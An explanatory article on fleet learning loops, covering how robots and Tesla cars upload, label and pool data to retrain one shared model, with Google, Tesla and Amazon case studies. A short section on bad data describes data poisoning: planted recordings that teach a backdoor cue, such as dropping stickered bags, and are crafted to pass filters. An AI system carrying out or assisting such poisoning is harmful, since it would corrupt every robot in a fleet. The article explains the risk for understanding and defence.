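# Fleet Learning Loops: How Data from Many Robots Retrains One Shared Model, and How Bad Data Reaches Every Robot

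## What a fleet learning loop is

A fleet learning loop is a method of improving many robots at once. A company or laboratory puts the same trained model on every robot it runs, collects recordings from those robots as they work, retrains the model on the pooled recordings, sends the new version back to all of them, and repeats the cycle. The robots may be arms in a warehouse, machines that restock shop shelves, or cars on public roads. They are a fleet because they all run copies of one shared model, which is a single set of weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the machine responds to its sensors.

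A fleet learning loop is attractive largely because it saves time. Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan (2016), in *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience*, argued that a robot limited to its own experience could take far too long to acquire a useful range of skills. A fleet gathers experience in parallel and encounters more situations than any one robot does. But any recording added to the pool, correct or not, can change the behaviour of every robot, including those that never encountered the recorded situation.

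### Once round the loop

Suppose a warehouse robot moves goods from a bin into boxes, and a retailer starts to stock crisps in a new kind of bag that is slippery and half full of air. The robot grips the bag as it would grip a carton, and drops it. This example is invented, but *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) singles out crisp bags as objects that deform and are hard to simulate.

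When the drop happened, the robot was running the *deployed* version of the shared model. Its software records each attempt at a task as an episode, which contains the camera footage, the arm's movements and the outcome. A small research fleet can upload every episode, but a large fleet produces more than is worth storing, and most are uninformative, so it has to *select* which ones to upload. An upload trigger, which is a rule or small classifier on the robot, might keep every episode in which the gripper closed on an object and then suddenly held nothing.

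The *upload* comes next, and it is less trivial than it sounds. Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When one robot learns, every robot knows if they can communicate*, claims that the fastest way to move robot data is still a person on foot. (He heads a connectivity company, so he has a reason to dwell on the problem.)

A recording is of little use for training until it has a *label*, which here means whether the attempt succeeded or what the robot should have done instead. People can add labels, and so can software, which is called auto-labelling. For example, in *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had their robots drop whatever they had picked up, and software then looked for the dropped object by subtracting one camera image from another.

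The labelled episode now joins the *pool*, a central store called the experience buffer. To *retrain* the model, a central computer (the learner) draws batches of data from the buffer and adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch to bring its output closer to the labels. One dropped bag among the 580,000 grasp attempts that Kalashnikov and colleagues collected would have little effect. The model changes noticeably when the buffer holds many such episodes, or when engineers raise the sampling weight of the few it has so that the learner draws them more often.

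Someone should *test* the new weights on cartons as well as on the bag before they go out, because retraining can cause a regression, where the new model fails at something the old one did correctly. The *release* then copies the weights to the robots. A cautious operator starts with a small part of the fleet (a staged rollout) and keeps the earlier version in case the robots have to go back to it (a rollback). If all goes well, robots at every site can then lift the bag, including sites that do not stock it yet, and their attempts supply the recordings for the next round.

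### Policies and how they learn

The policy is the part of a model that turns what a robot senses into its next action. In *QT-Opt*, the policy took in an image from a camera mounted over the robot's shoulder, the gripper's height, and whether the gripper was open. It output a small movement, a command to open or close the gripper, or a signal that the attempt was over. The robot repeated this for at most 20 steps, taking a new image before each movement.

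Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Because the instruction is part of the input, one VLA can control robots that do quite different jobs, and those robots can then pool their data.

Imitation learning, one of the two main ways to train a policy, teaches a model to copy a person. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a person steers the robot through a task with hand controls while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state. During training, the model is given one moment from the recording and predicts the next action. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and what the person did. In this basic form, the model receives no information about whether the person's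 action was good.

Reinforcement learning uses outcomes instead. The robot tries something and receives a reward. In *QT-Opt*, the reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for each step. From many episodes, the learner estimates how much reward to expect after a given action in a given situation, and the robot picks the action with the highest estimate. Herzog and colleagues interpret that estimate as the robot's probability of success. A dropped bag is useful because it lowers the estimate for that way of gripping, whereas plain imitation can't learn from the failure unless somebody also demonstrates a better grip.

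Interventions supply such demonstrations. In an intervention, a human takes over from the robot, and a recording of the human's actions can serve as a correction. In a method called HG-DAgger, a supervisor watches the robot and steps in only when it is about to fail. This takes less effort than demonstrating whole tasks and provides corrections where the policy is weak.

Robots collect data on the job because of distribution shift, which Herzog and colleagues define as a learned model doing worse when its working conditions don't match the conditions in its training data. The new crisp bag is one example. A less obvious cause is the policy's own small errors, which carry the robot into positions that no demonstrator got into. It errs again there, and over a long task the errors compound. Extra expert demonstrations are of limited help because experts rarely make the robot's mistakes. In *SOP*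 (2026), a training system for robot fleets from the robot maker Agibot, three hours of learning on the job improved one model more than 80 extra hours of demonstrations did.

### Copies of the weights, not a hive mind

Each robot in the fleet runs its own copy of the model's weights, which doesn't change until a new version arrives. A robot that drops a bag at nine o'clock will grip the next one in much the same way at five past, and so will the robot beside it. Popular accounts sometimes call such a fleet a hive mind, but this is misleading because the robots neither think together nor instantly learn from one another's experience.

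In Google's early shared-learning experiments, robots periodically uploaded what they had learned to a server and downloaded the latest version, according to New Atlas. Newer systems do the same thing faster. In *SOP*, robots switch to new weights only at safe points, such as between episodes, because switching partway through an episode would mix two policies in one recording. A robot that temporarily loses its connection keeps using the version it has, so a fleet can run more than one version at a time. This makes it harder to work out which model did what, but it also means that a bad new version may not reach every robot at once.

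### Where the idea came from

Elon Musk gave the best-known description of fleet learning at a Tesla event in October 2015: "When one car learns something, they all learn it." Fehrenbacher (2015) reported the remark in *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*, along with Musk's description of each driver as an "expert trainer" for the company's Autopilot software. She explained that the cars sent data to the cloud, and that Tesla trained its algorithms on it, tested them and put them into upcoming software.

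Google ran the early experiments with robot arms. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), between 6 and 14 arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, without any hand labelling. Roughly half the attempts were random movements, which succeeded between 10% and 30% of the time. The latest version of a network trained on all the data collected so far controlled the rest. The researchers updated that network four times during the experiment, so it was already a learning loop, though a slow one. In 2018, *QT-Opt* used seven arms over several weeks and reached 96% success on objects that were not in its training set. In both experiments, the researchers filled the bins that the arms grasped from.

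Herzog and colleagues ran a learning loop in three office buildings over 24 months, using a fleet of 23 robots to move misplaced rubbish into the right bin at 30 waste stations. The final system sorted about 84% of misplaced objects in tests modelled on what the robots had met in the offices. Most of its real-world experience came from "robot classrooms", where 20 robots practised all day. Levine and Herzog (2023), in *Robotic deep RL at scale*, count 540,000 trials from the classrooms and 32,500 from the offices, under 6% of the total. On some days the offices did not produce much rubbish. The researchers partly made up for this by restaging office scenes in the classroom, but the experiment left open whether a loop could rely mainly on data from robots at work.

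### Slow loops and fast loops

Loops differ widely in how long one round takes. A carmaker's loop is slow because the retrained model reaches customers in a software release, and releases tend to be weeks or months apart. The waste-sorting project's loop was faster, with a new policy going to the classroom robots every week.

The research fleets of 2026 move data and models between robots and the learner in minutes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, timed both transfers on a fleet of 16 robots. Half of all episodes were available to the learner within 41 seconds of the robot producing them, though about one in a hundred took two and a half minutes or longer. A new model typically took 38 seconds to reach a robot from the learner. 孙, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *百台机器人如何“向同伴学习”？* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that the same kind of experiment had grown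 to nearly a hundred robots by the autumn.

A fast loop can correct a common mistake within hours, but it leaves very little time for anyone to check a batch of data before it affects every robot. *SOP* and *Learning while Deploying* both describe procedures that send out updated weights without testing them first. That seems defensible in an experiment where staff are ready to take over, but much less so for robots working among customers. A slow loop leaves time for testing, but a fault that the tests miss stays on every car until the next release, unless the maker rolls the software back.

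### Three kinds of bad data

Training reduces an average error over data drawn from the pool. Good and bad recordings enter that average in the same way, and both affect the single set of weights sent to the fleet. Musk's sentence can therefore apply to mistakes too, since what one car learns wrongly, the others may also learn. How far this happens depends a good deal on what is wrong with the data.

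Data can be unrepresentative even when every recording is accurate. If three of forty sites send in most of the episodes with bags, the shared model becomes good at handling bags stocked and stacked the way they are at those three sites. This over-representation is called skew. The extreme case is a pool fed by one robot. In *SOP*, success at restocking groceries rose from 80.5% with one robot to 92.5% with four, over the same three hours. *SOP* suggests this is partly because a model trained by a single robot picks up the quirks of a single workstation, but the experiment did not separate this effect from that of the extra data four robots collect.

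Faulty data is wrong by accident. For example, someone may knock a camera out of line, or an automatic check may misjudge an outcome. One of the two checks in Google's 2016 experiment counted a grasp as successful if the gripper's fingers had stopped more than a centimetre apart, so it would presumably have counted a secure grip on a thin bag as a failure. Human corrections can also be faulty. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy with HG-DAgger, it scored slightly worse at making tea than a policy trained on demonstrations alone (0.60 against 0.64), and they suspect the corrections were inconsistent with each other. The gap is small and the explanation is a guess. The same method gave the best results in *SOP*, on different tasks, so corrections in general are very unlikely to be the problem.

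Adversarial data is data that somebody adds deliberately to change what the model learns. This is called data poisoning. A person with access to a few robots at one site might record several hundred attempts in which the robot lets go of any bag with a certain sticker. The retrained model could then drop stickered bags at every site while handling ordinary bags as well as before. The sticker is a backdoor cue, meaning an object, phrase or starting position that triggers the planted behaviour.

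A remedy for one kind of bad data can be useless against another. A filter that removes broken recordings doesn't correct skew, because the individual recordings are fine. More data from the same sites may average out random faults but make the skew worse. A filter that catches accidental faults, such as those from a misaligned camera, can miss an attack, because the attacker can study the filter and design recordings to pass it. The kinds can also overlap. If all the operators at one large warehouse correct the robot in the same clumsy way, their data is both faulty and over-represented.

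## How Tesla's cars select, upload and label driving data

Tesla calls its fleet learning loop the "data engine". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), that the company's cars together record roughly 500 years of driving every day. Most of that driving is boring, he added, so the cars do the first round of filtering themselves.

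Nearly all public information about the data engine comes from Tesla, through its privacy notices, a regulatory filing, and talks by Elluswamy and by Andrej Karpathy, who led the self-driving work in 2021. The figures below are Tesla's claims unless an outside observer supplied them.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a network runs on a customer's car, but its outputs don't reach the steering, accelerator or brakes. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said the data lets it compare a new feature with the existing Autopilot and with "how drivers actually drive". Tesla also noted in the letter that these cars are not autonomous vehicles under California law.

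If the background network predicts that the car will hold a steady speed and the driver brakes hard, shadow mode reveals a disagreement. The network may have missed a hazard, or the driver may just have spotted a petrol station, and someone still has to work out which.

Outsiders saw some signs of this in 2017. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* reported that an owner known as verygreen, who extracted data from his car, found that software running in the background could recognise construction zones. Other owners noticed their cars uploading more. Teslarati reported that that year's firmware also logged driver interventions, whether by steering, braking or using the Autopilot stalk.

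Shadow mode can't show how a network's small errors would compound if it were in control, however much data it collects. If the background network would have steered slightly left, the car doesn't move left, and the next camera image shows the result of the human's steering. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, made the related point that models trained on drivers' data can look amazing in "open-loop" tests, where the model's output doesn't affect what comes next, without that result carrying over to how the car drives.

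### Upload triggers

Karpathy described the upload triggers at CVPR 2021, a computer vision conference. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reported more than 200 of them, and the newsletter Dynamically Typed gave the number as 221, all implemented by hand. Some checked for signs of an error, such as a mismatch between two cameras' detections of an object, or between a camera and the radar. Others detected scenes that engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances and exits, or cars with objects on the roof.

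*How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, by codecompass00, describes a Karpathy patent that explains how a car can recognise a specific kind of scene without much extra computing. The car already runs a large network that turns camera images into features, numerical summaries of what is in view. A small classifier uses those features to score the scene. If the score passes a threshold, the car marks the data for upload, and people at Tesla review and label it.

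Because the large network has already done the difficult processing, engineers can train a classifier on a small set of examples, and one car can run many classifiers. The car can also switch on a classifier only where it is useful, such as one for tunnel exits when the map shows a tunnel ahead. The classifiers are separate from the software that drives the car, so Tesla could send out a new one and start collecting data within minutes.

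A patent is weak evidence of what runs on the cars, but Elluswamy gave a similar account in 2025. He listed explicit triggers, small networks aimed at specific scenarios, and a constant comparison between what the model predicted and what then happened. The comparison is the most general method because nobody has to anticipate the scene.

The car sends short clips. The clips in Karpathy's 2021 dataset lasted ten seconds. At Tesla's AI Day later that year, Elluswamy described clips of 45 seconds to a minute that contained video, GPS positions, odometry and motion-sensor readings, according to CleanTechnica. These clips came from both customers' cars and Tesla's own engineering cars.

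### Labelling with hindsight

To train the networks it used in 2021, Tesla needed to know where each vehicle in a clip was and how fast it was moving. It first paid an outside firm to label the data, but the firm worked slowly and its labels were low quality. Tesla then built its own team, which had grown to more than 1,000 people by AI Day, but even this team could not label as much data as the networks needed.

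Unlike the software in the car, auto-labelling software in a data centre can run networks that are far too large and slow for driving, and it also has the frames recorded after the moment it is labelling. If a lorry hides a motorcycle for two seconds, the car's software has to estimate where the motorcycle is. The labelling software can use the frames after the motorcycle reappears to work out where it must have been.

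The software can also combine recordings from different cars that passed the same place on different trips, as CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021) noted. *Tesla's master plan for autonomy* (Jost, 2023) described a demonstration in which clips from several cars became one three-dimensional model of a road, including its kerbs, crossings and painted text. Elluswamy said at the time that auto-labelling used about 30% of a cluster of 14,000 graphics processors, and training used the rest.

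Human reviewers then clean, verify and edit the labels. According to TechTalks, Karpathy did not say how much of this they do. The amount matters for the fleet because labelling software that gets the length of trailers wrong is likely to repeat the error across many clips, and the retrained model then learns it. A tired person's mistakes are more scattered, so many of them average out in training.

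### Seven rounds to replace the radar

In his 2021 talk, Karpathy described the whole cycle for one project. Tesla wanted a network that could judge the distance, speed and acceleration of other vehicles from eight cameras, so it could stop fitting its cars with radar. According to *Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on the talk posted on HackMD, bridges and manhole covers made the radar trigger false braking, and the radar could lose track of the car ahead when that car braked very hard.

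The team trained a first version of the network on a starting dataset and ran it in shadow mode on customers' cars, alongside the older system, which combined cameras and radar. The upload triggers fired when the new network's output conflicted with the older system, the radar or the driver's behaviour.

One of Karpathy's examples was a car ahead disappearing in a cloud of dust. The new network might briefly lose the car while the radar still detected it, and the disagreement would trigger an upload. At the data centre, the labelling software could use the car's path before and after the cloud to label it inside the cloud. A person could correct any remaining errors, and the clip would join the training set. The engineers then retrained the network, returned it to shadow mode, and adjusted the triggers to collect more examples of whatever it still got wrong.

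The team repeated this loop seven times. The resulting dataset held one million clips and six billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes. According to the viewer's notes, the effort took 20 people four months, while TechTalks says the four months were spent developing the triggers. NVIDIA, which supplied the processors, published the same clip count and total size. All these accounts come from one talk, so their agreement confirms only what Karpathy said.

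The six billion labels are also less varied than labels for six billion separate objects would be. They average 6,000 per clip, and a ten-second clip at 36 frames a second has 360 frames, so each frame has about 17 labels. If Tesla counted each object again in every frame, as seems likely, most of the labels are for the same vehicles a fraction of a second later.

Karpathy said the new system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was now adding noise. According to the viewer's notes, the new system began slowing for a stationary object from 180 metres away, whereas the older one did not detect it until 110 metres. The evidence on crashes was much weaker. The notes give one crash per five million miles for the older system and no rate for the new one, which had driven 15 million miles, only 1.7 million of them on Autopilot. At the old rate, 1.7 million miles would produce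 about a third of a crash, so even a crash-free record over that distance would be little evidence that the new system was safer.

### The driver's action becomes the label

Tesla has since moved to a single network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration. In 2025, Elluswamy said the cars had worked this way for the last few years. Engineers call this design end-to-end because no separate stage lists the surrounding objects and passes that list to a planner.

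The change to imitation learning removes the need for much of the labelling, because the label is what the driver did next, which the car has already recorded. Training a network to detect vehicles, by contrast, requires a person or a program to mark the vehicles in each clip.

Elluswamy's favourite example is a large puddle. To avoid it, the car has to cross into the oncoming lane, which is usually wrong but sensible if the driver can see that the road ahead is empty. An engineer would struggle to write a rule that weighs the puddle against the risk of oncoming traffic, but the driver's steering provides an answer for that road at that moment.

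The recorded driving may be a bad example, though. A network that copies an accurate recording of someone rolling through a stop sign learns to do the same. In a June 2026 talk, Elluswamy said that the worst human drivers "do horrible things for no good reason". The quality of the labels now depends largely on whose driving Tesla chooses to copy.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. In its *Article 39* filing, which seeks approval for the system in Europe, Tesla says the network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Some of that driving comes from a programme called Golden Manual, in which trained operators drive by hand to produce training data. They had covered 1,953,566 miles in Europe, including about 200,000 in Germany and 183,000 in Britain.

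By the filing's figures, Tesla owners in Europe drove about 8.9 billion miles by hand in 2025 in cars with active safety features, or more than 4,500 miles for each Golden Manual mile. But each group's influence on the model also depends on the sampling weights, which neither the filing's description of the programme nor Elluswamy's 2025 talk includes. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the car's behaviour on a European roundabout comes mainly from Tesla's trained drivers or from its customers.

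Tesla still uses some object labels. The same network can also output vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, which engineers use for debugging and which can help it learn the right actions. Elluswamy explained that the network needs this help because it can easily learn a false connection from so much input, such as braking because tree branches are moving. By his rough count, 30 seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens (the small units into which the input is divided), which the network has to reduce to two, one for steering and one for acceleration. An engineer can see the mistake if the network draws a box around a vehicle that isn't there, but a car that brakes at the right times for the wrong reason appears to work correctly until it brakes for moving branches on an empty road.

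### Reinforcement learning and generated scenes

Copying drivers does not teach a network to recover from its own errors, and Tesla has described another way to train it in recent talks. The company has built a world simulator, a second network that takes past video and a driving action and generates the video that would follow. The driving network chooses an action, the simulator generates the next images, and the driving network responds to them, so its mistakes affect what happens next in the generated video.

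The simulator can learn even from clips that would be poor examples to copy. Its task is only to predict what follows from an action, so any kind of driving is good enough, Elluswamy said in 2025. He suggested using the simulator for reinforcement learning by letting the simulated car drive for a very long time and checking that it doesn't hit anything. In June 2026 he again said that Tesla can train on generated scenes to "close the reinforcement learning loop". He also showed how engineers can alter a recorded scene, for example by making a car on an ordinary highway cut in front of the Tesla.

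Elluswamy did not say in his 2025 talk how much of a released version's training consisted of reinforcement learning or generated video, and his remarks in June 2026 don't settle it either. The choice of fleet data still matters, because the simulator trains on the same recordings as the driving network. If the cars rarely send clips of flooded roads, the simulator has little data for learning how a car behaves in deep water.

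### What the triggers miss

The million clips from 2021 total about 2,800 hours of driving. At the rate Elluswamy gave in 2026, the fleet drives that much in under a minute. Tesla had fewer cars in 2021 and has collected far more data since, but the cars still send only a small part of what they record.

That matters because the cars don't reliably send the moments that expose a weakness. A trigger based on disagreement needs two sources that disagree. If the network fails to detect a cyclist at a junction and the driver doesn't notice the cyclist either, the moment looks like ordinary driving, and the car doesn't mark it for upload unless there is a collision.

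Removing the radar made this somewhat worse, because a car without radar can't report that its radar and cameras disagree. Tesla has other ways to check. Its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) lists radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, among the sensors on the company's marked test cars. But those cars encounter only what happens on the roads where Tesla sends them.

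Triggers for particular scenes have a different weakness, because somebody has to think of the scene first. An audience member at the 2021 talk asked whether Tesla could generate triggers automatically. Karpathy thought this would be very tricky, because general triggers would not correctly represent the ways the network fails. He said "you as a person have to intuit" that tunnels are a challenge.

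Drivers' habits also affect which failures reach Tesla. In the company's figures for North America in 2025, local access roads, such as residential streets, made up 4% of the miles customers drove with Full Self-Driving on its Hardware 4 computer, but 11% of the miles people drove manually in cars with active safety features. Interventions can happen only while the system is driving, so fewer of them probably happen on residential streets than those streets' share of ordinary driving would suggest, though shadow mode can fill some of the gap.

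In its article on Karpathy's talk, TechTalks made the broader criticism that no collection of past driving covers everything that can happen on an open road. It added that deep learning models handle cause and effect poorly in situations missing from their training data. Researchers disagree about whether a large and varied enough dataset solves the problem.

Tesla says that events too rare for any one driver to encounter happen somewhere in the fleet every day, and that it can request recordings of a specific kind of event. Its best example is cars braking unnecessarily for vehicles parked at the roadside. Engineers searched the fleet for similar cases and added 14,000 videos to the training set. Jost quotes Elluswamy as saying that the retrained network could infer that a car with no driver in it must be parked.

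This works well for failures that someone has noticed, such as false braking, which drivers easily notice. It works less well for failures like the undetected cyclist, because Tesla can't request more examples of a problem it doesn't know about. Comparing predictions with outcomes should catch some of these, but only when the outcome visibly differs from the prediction.

Elluswamy has also argued that the network can handle conditions missing from its training data. He said in June 2026 that the first version Tesla shipped in China had been trained with "literally zero China data", and he showed videos of it reversing along a mountain road to let another car pass. The videos show that the network can generalise, but Tesla chose them, and they don't show how often it failed on such roads.

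### What owners agree to

Camera data stays in the car by default. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the car may share recordings for fleet learning only if the owner consents, and the owner can change this setting on the touchscreen at any time. WhichCar's *Tesla details data privacy policy* states that dashcam footage and recordings from Sentry Mode, which monitors a parked car, are not shared for fleet learning. Sharing footage from the cabin camera requires separate consent, and Tesla can link that footage to the owner's account if a safety-critical event occurs while the Full Self-Driving beta is enabled.

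Owners consent to fleet-learning recordings in general. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* describes video clips that "may be several MBs" and that cars collect "only in limited scenarios". This gives owners little idea which scenes will trigger an upload. The stated size is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 dataset, which averages 1.5 gigabytes per clip. The cars may compress the video heavily before sending it, or the dataset's petabytes may include data that Tesla added later.

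Axios' *What Tesla knows about you* (2019) noted that bystanders filmed by the cars' cameras can't opt out. For its own test cars, Tesla relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis in European data law that doesn't require passers-by to consent. Tesla says their rights over the footage may be limited because it doesn't collect the footage in a way that identifies them.

Anonymity is the main protection for owners. Tesla says it does not link fleet-learning recordings to a person or vehicle except after a collision or when an airbag has gone off. In an early message to owners, quoted by Electrek, Tesla went further, saying there was "no way to search our system" for a specific car's clips.

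That is good for privacy, but it makes bad data harder to remove. If one car's camera had been misaligned for months, or its owner had tampered with it, Tesla could not look up that car's clips and delete them, but would have to find them by what they show. Some owners say Tesla has changed its wording on data sharing since that message, so the early statement may no longer describe the system.

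## How warehouse and service robots pool experience across sites

Amazon can trace its robots' training data more easily than Tesla can trace a driver's clip. When a sorting arm in Amazon's Robin fleet tries to lift a package, the record includes a code for the station, the type of arm and the type of gripper, according to *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). The arms take packages off a conveyor belt one at a time, scan them and set them on small wheeled robots that carry them to the right loading point. Amazon has published detailed results from this fleet, although its own staff ran the tests.

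### Why picking suits the loop

Picking robots make many short attempts. Ambi Robotics claims its parcel-sorting robots have sorted 150 million packages in 250,000 hours of production, or about one every six seconds. The Robin fleet reached 5 million packages a day during the 2023 study. At that rate, it needs under three hours to match the number of grasp attempts that *QT-Opt* collected over several weeks.

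Sensors can also check most outcomes immediately. When a suction cup seals against a box, the air pressure inside the cup drops, and it rises again if the seal breaks. A scale can detect when the robot has lifted two items instead of one. A barcode scan confirms which item it is holding, and a camera can show whether the item arrived. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Covariant, a company that makes software for picking robots, included pressure-sensor readings in its training data.

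These automatic checks show whether the item moved, but they can miss damage. A clumsy pick can bend a book or break a glass, and a suction cup can tear the label off a package. Each of these picks could still count as a success if the item reached its destination.

The sensors also may not record why a pick failed. Li and colleagues found that a sizeable share of Robin's failures came from causes the model had no information about, such as worn suction cups. In the training data, such a failure may look like a sound grip on an easy box that failed for no clear reason.

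Picking robots can also be useful before they learn anything. Robin originally followed rules written by engineers, such as taking the highest package first and gripping it near the middle. In one large test, rules of this kind succeeded on about 92% of picks, so the robots could do useful work while they collected the data for the first learned model.

### One failed pick, from the belt to the next model

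Suppose a crumpled plastic mailer is lying on top of a box on Robin's belt. A camera points straight down at the pile, and a neural network outlines each package and labels its material. Software then generates several possible picks for each package. A pick specifies where the gripper should touch, at what angle, and which of its eight suction cups to switch on.

The shared model estimates each pick's chance of success, and the software ranks the picks by that estimate. The arm carries out the highest-ranked pick it can reach without hitting anything. This time it picks up the mailer, which slips off on the way.

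A perception system detects when a package hasn't reached its wheeled robot. According to Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, the arm has to try again if the package is still on the belt, which takes extra time. If the package has fallen elsewhere, a person has to step in, and Amazon calls this an "amnesty" case. Wessling (2022), in *How Amazon trained its robot Robin to sort packages*, reported that Robin also detects when it has put two packages on one wheeled robot, tries to correct the mistake, and calls a person if it can't.

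The failed pick is now a labelled training example, with a colour image, a depth image, the station details and the outcome, and nobody had to watch the video. But the network that outlines packages still needs human labels. Wessling reported that images on which Robin has low confidence go automatically to people for labelling. This process misses errors the network makes with high confidence. If it outlines two white envelopes as one, for example, the first sign of trouble may be a double pick.

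Failures are scarce in the raw data, so the engineers oversampled them. Their main training set had 59,646 failures among about 395,000 picks, or 15%, compared with about 6% in their test data. Oversampling tends to make a model overestimate every pick's chance of failure, but this does little harm here because Robin uses the estimates to rank picks.

The model is simple. Software reduces each pick to a list of measurements, including the package's height, the flatness of its surface, the number of active suction cups and how squarely they meet the surface. A set of decision trees, which split the picks by one measurement after another, uses that list to estimate the probability that the pick will succeed. After retraining on the mailer's failure, the model gives slightly lower estimates for similar picks on crumpled surfaces at every station that receives the new version. In 2022, according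 to Wessling, Amazon was retraining Robin every few days and hoped to release updates several times a week.

### What Robin's data improved

Amazon compared the learned model with its hand-written rules by splitting a small part of the fleet's work among six methods, with about 1.16 million picks each. The best set of rules succeeded on 92.28% of picks and the best learned method on 93.73%, a difference of about 16,600 failures. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that simple before-and-after comparisons had become unreliable because the differences between methods were so small. By then the fleet was handling up to 6 million packages a day.

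This is good evidence that learning from the fleet's records works better than the rules did. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from pooling, because none of the six groups used a model trained on a single station's picks. The training data came from hundreds of stations, and a few of them might have been enough.

The 2023 study also reports that retraining on more recent data improved the model. The study measured this by the chance that the model ranks a random successful pick above a random failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On picks near the centre of a package, the model trained on newer data scored 0.755 and the one trained on older data scored 0.725. But the newer dataset was also about 70% larger, so the improvement may have come partly from its size. On picks made anywhere on the package, the newer data gave no advantage (0.802 against 0.807).

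Making the data more varied had a clearer effect. The old rules favoured the middle of each package, so the pool contained few picks near the edge, which the robot needs when something blocks the middle. The researchers replaced about a tenth of the training picks with ones aimed at random points, keeping the dataset the same size. The score on picks made anywhere rose from 0.802 to 0.848, while the score on central picks barely changed.

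A loop that records only its robots' usual actions would miss this gain, but experiments on working robots cost money. In the six-way test, the version of the rules that chose random points failed about 109,000 times, roughly 20,000 more than the version that aimed for the centre. An operator has to accept some extra dropped packages to get a better model later.

In 2025, Amazon tested a second model that slightly shifts a proposed pick to make it more likely to succeed. Researchers created nearly 28,000 training examples by varying 1,000 real picks on a computer. The original success model labeled each variation as an improvement or not, so its mistakes could pass into the new model.

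Across two million picks in test cells, the rate of missed packages fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, while double picks rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%. Li and colleagues suggest that a better grip may also make it easier to lift a second package by accident. They also point out that the success model had learned only from missed picks. Its training therefore did not directly discourage double picks. At 6 million packages a day, the same changes would mean about 26,000 fewer misses and 3,000 more double picks.

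### One model for many customers

Amazon owns the data from all its Robin stations, so it can pool that data without asking another company. Covariant had to pool data across its customers, which included the retailers Crate & Barrel and Bonprix. When Covariant first launched publicly, co-founder Pieter Abbeel said in a press release quoted by NVIDIA that its systems in Europe and North America were "already learning from one another".

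In March 2024 Covariant introduced RFM-1, a model with 8 billion weights. It learned from text, images, video, robot actions and physical measurements by predicting the next item in a sequence that could mix all of them. RoboticsTomorrow's *Covariant Introduces RFM-1 to Give Robots the Human-like Ability to Reason* (2024) quotes the company as saying that its robots had collected tens of millions of trajectories (records of a robot's movements through a task) at "dozens of customers around the world".

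The attraction for a new customer is a robot that can already handle most goods. SoftwareOne's *Covariant Brain*, a reseller's listing, advertises "fleet learning across all connected robots" and good performance without manual configuration. *Giving Robots Human-like Reasoning Capabilities*, a post by Sohn, Nagabandi and other Covariant staff, claims that the company's robots often complete 1,000 successful cycles an hour with over 99% precision. No independent test backs up that figure, and "often" leaves open how the robots perform on the most difficult goods. If "99% precision" means that one attempt in a hundred fails, each robot would fail about ten times an hour.

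Ambi took a narrower approach with PRIME-1, the model it released in January 2025. RoboticsTomorrow's *Ambi Robotics Deploys PRIME-1* (2025) emphasises that the training data came from identical machines, so a difference between two recordings can't come from a different design of arm. The data covered 150,000 operating hours and made up about 1% of everything the company had collected, according to an article on Ambi Robotics' website. Ambi probably kept a small selection of images from each hour, rather than 1% of the hours. If the 150,000 hours were 1% of the total, Ambi would have had 15 million hours of data, but a later announcement, AM 920 The Answer's *Ambi Robotics Expands AmbiOS Physical AI Platform with AI Skill Suite*, gives a total of just over 250,000.

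Ambi has since begun to license PRIME-1's skills to other companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that these skills could run on third-party warehouse robots, which differ from the identical machines that produced the model's original data. A sorting error the model learned in a parcel warehouse could therefore reappear in another manufacturer's robot. The claim that the model achieves "superhuman performance" comes from Ambi's own announcement.

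### A shared base with local parts

A vendor can train a shared base model on data from every site and then adjust a copy for each site or type of work, which is called fine-tuning. The adjusted copy may do better on local goods, but the vendor then has many versions to test and maintain. Corrections made to one copy stay in that copy unless the vendor uses the data from those corrections to retrain the base model.

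The best evidence on this choice comes from Amazon's research on a different job, picking loose products out of a pile. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model trained first to fill in hidden patches of pictures and then to predict whether a pick would succeed. On the ranking measure used in the Robin study, here on a scale of 100, the model scored 84.4 when the first stage used only a public collection of ordinary images. It scored 90.6 when that stage also included 343,000 images from Amazon's picking stations.

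Even 1% of those images, about 3,400, raised the score to 87.9. This suggests that a site with little data can benefit from training on its own images. But every version in the comparison also learned from the full set of 275,000 labelled picks, so a new customer with 3,400 images and no labelled picks shouldn't expect the same result.

The researchers also tried moving a model from one job to another by using a base trained on loose products for packages. The base scored 85.4 when they kept it fixed and 87.4 when they let it adapt to packages. A simple model that used measurements chosen by engineers scored 86.5, so experience with loose products was useful here only if the base could adapt. A base trained on package images from the start did best, with 88.3.

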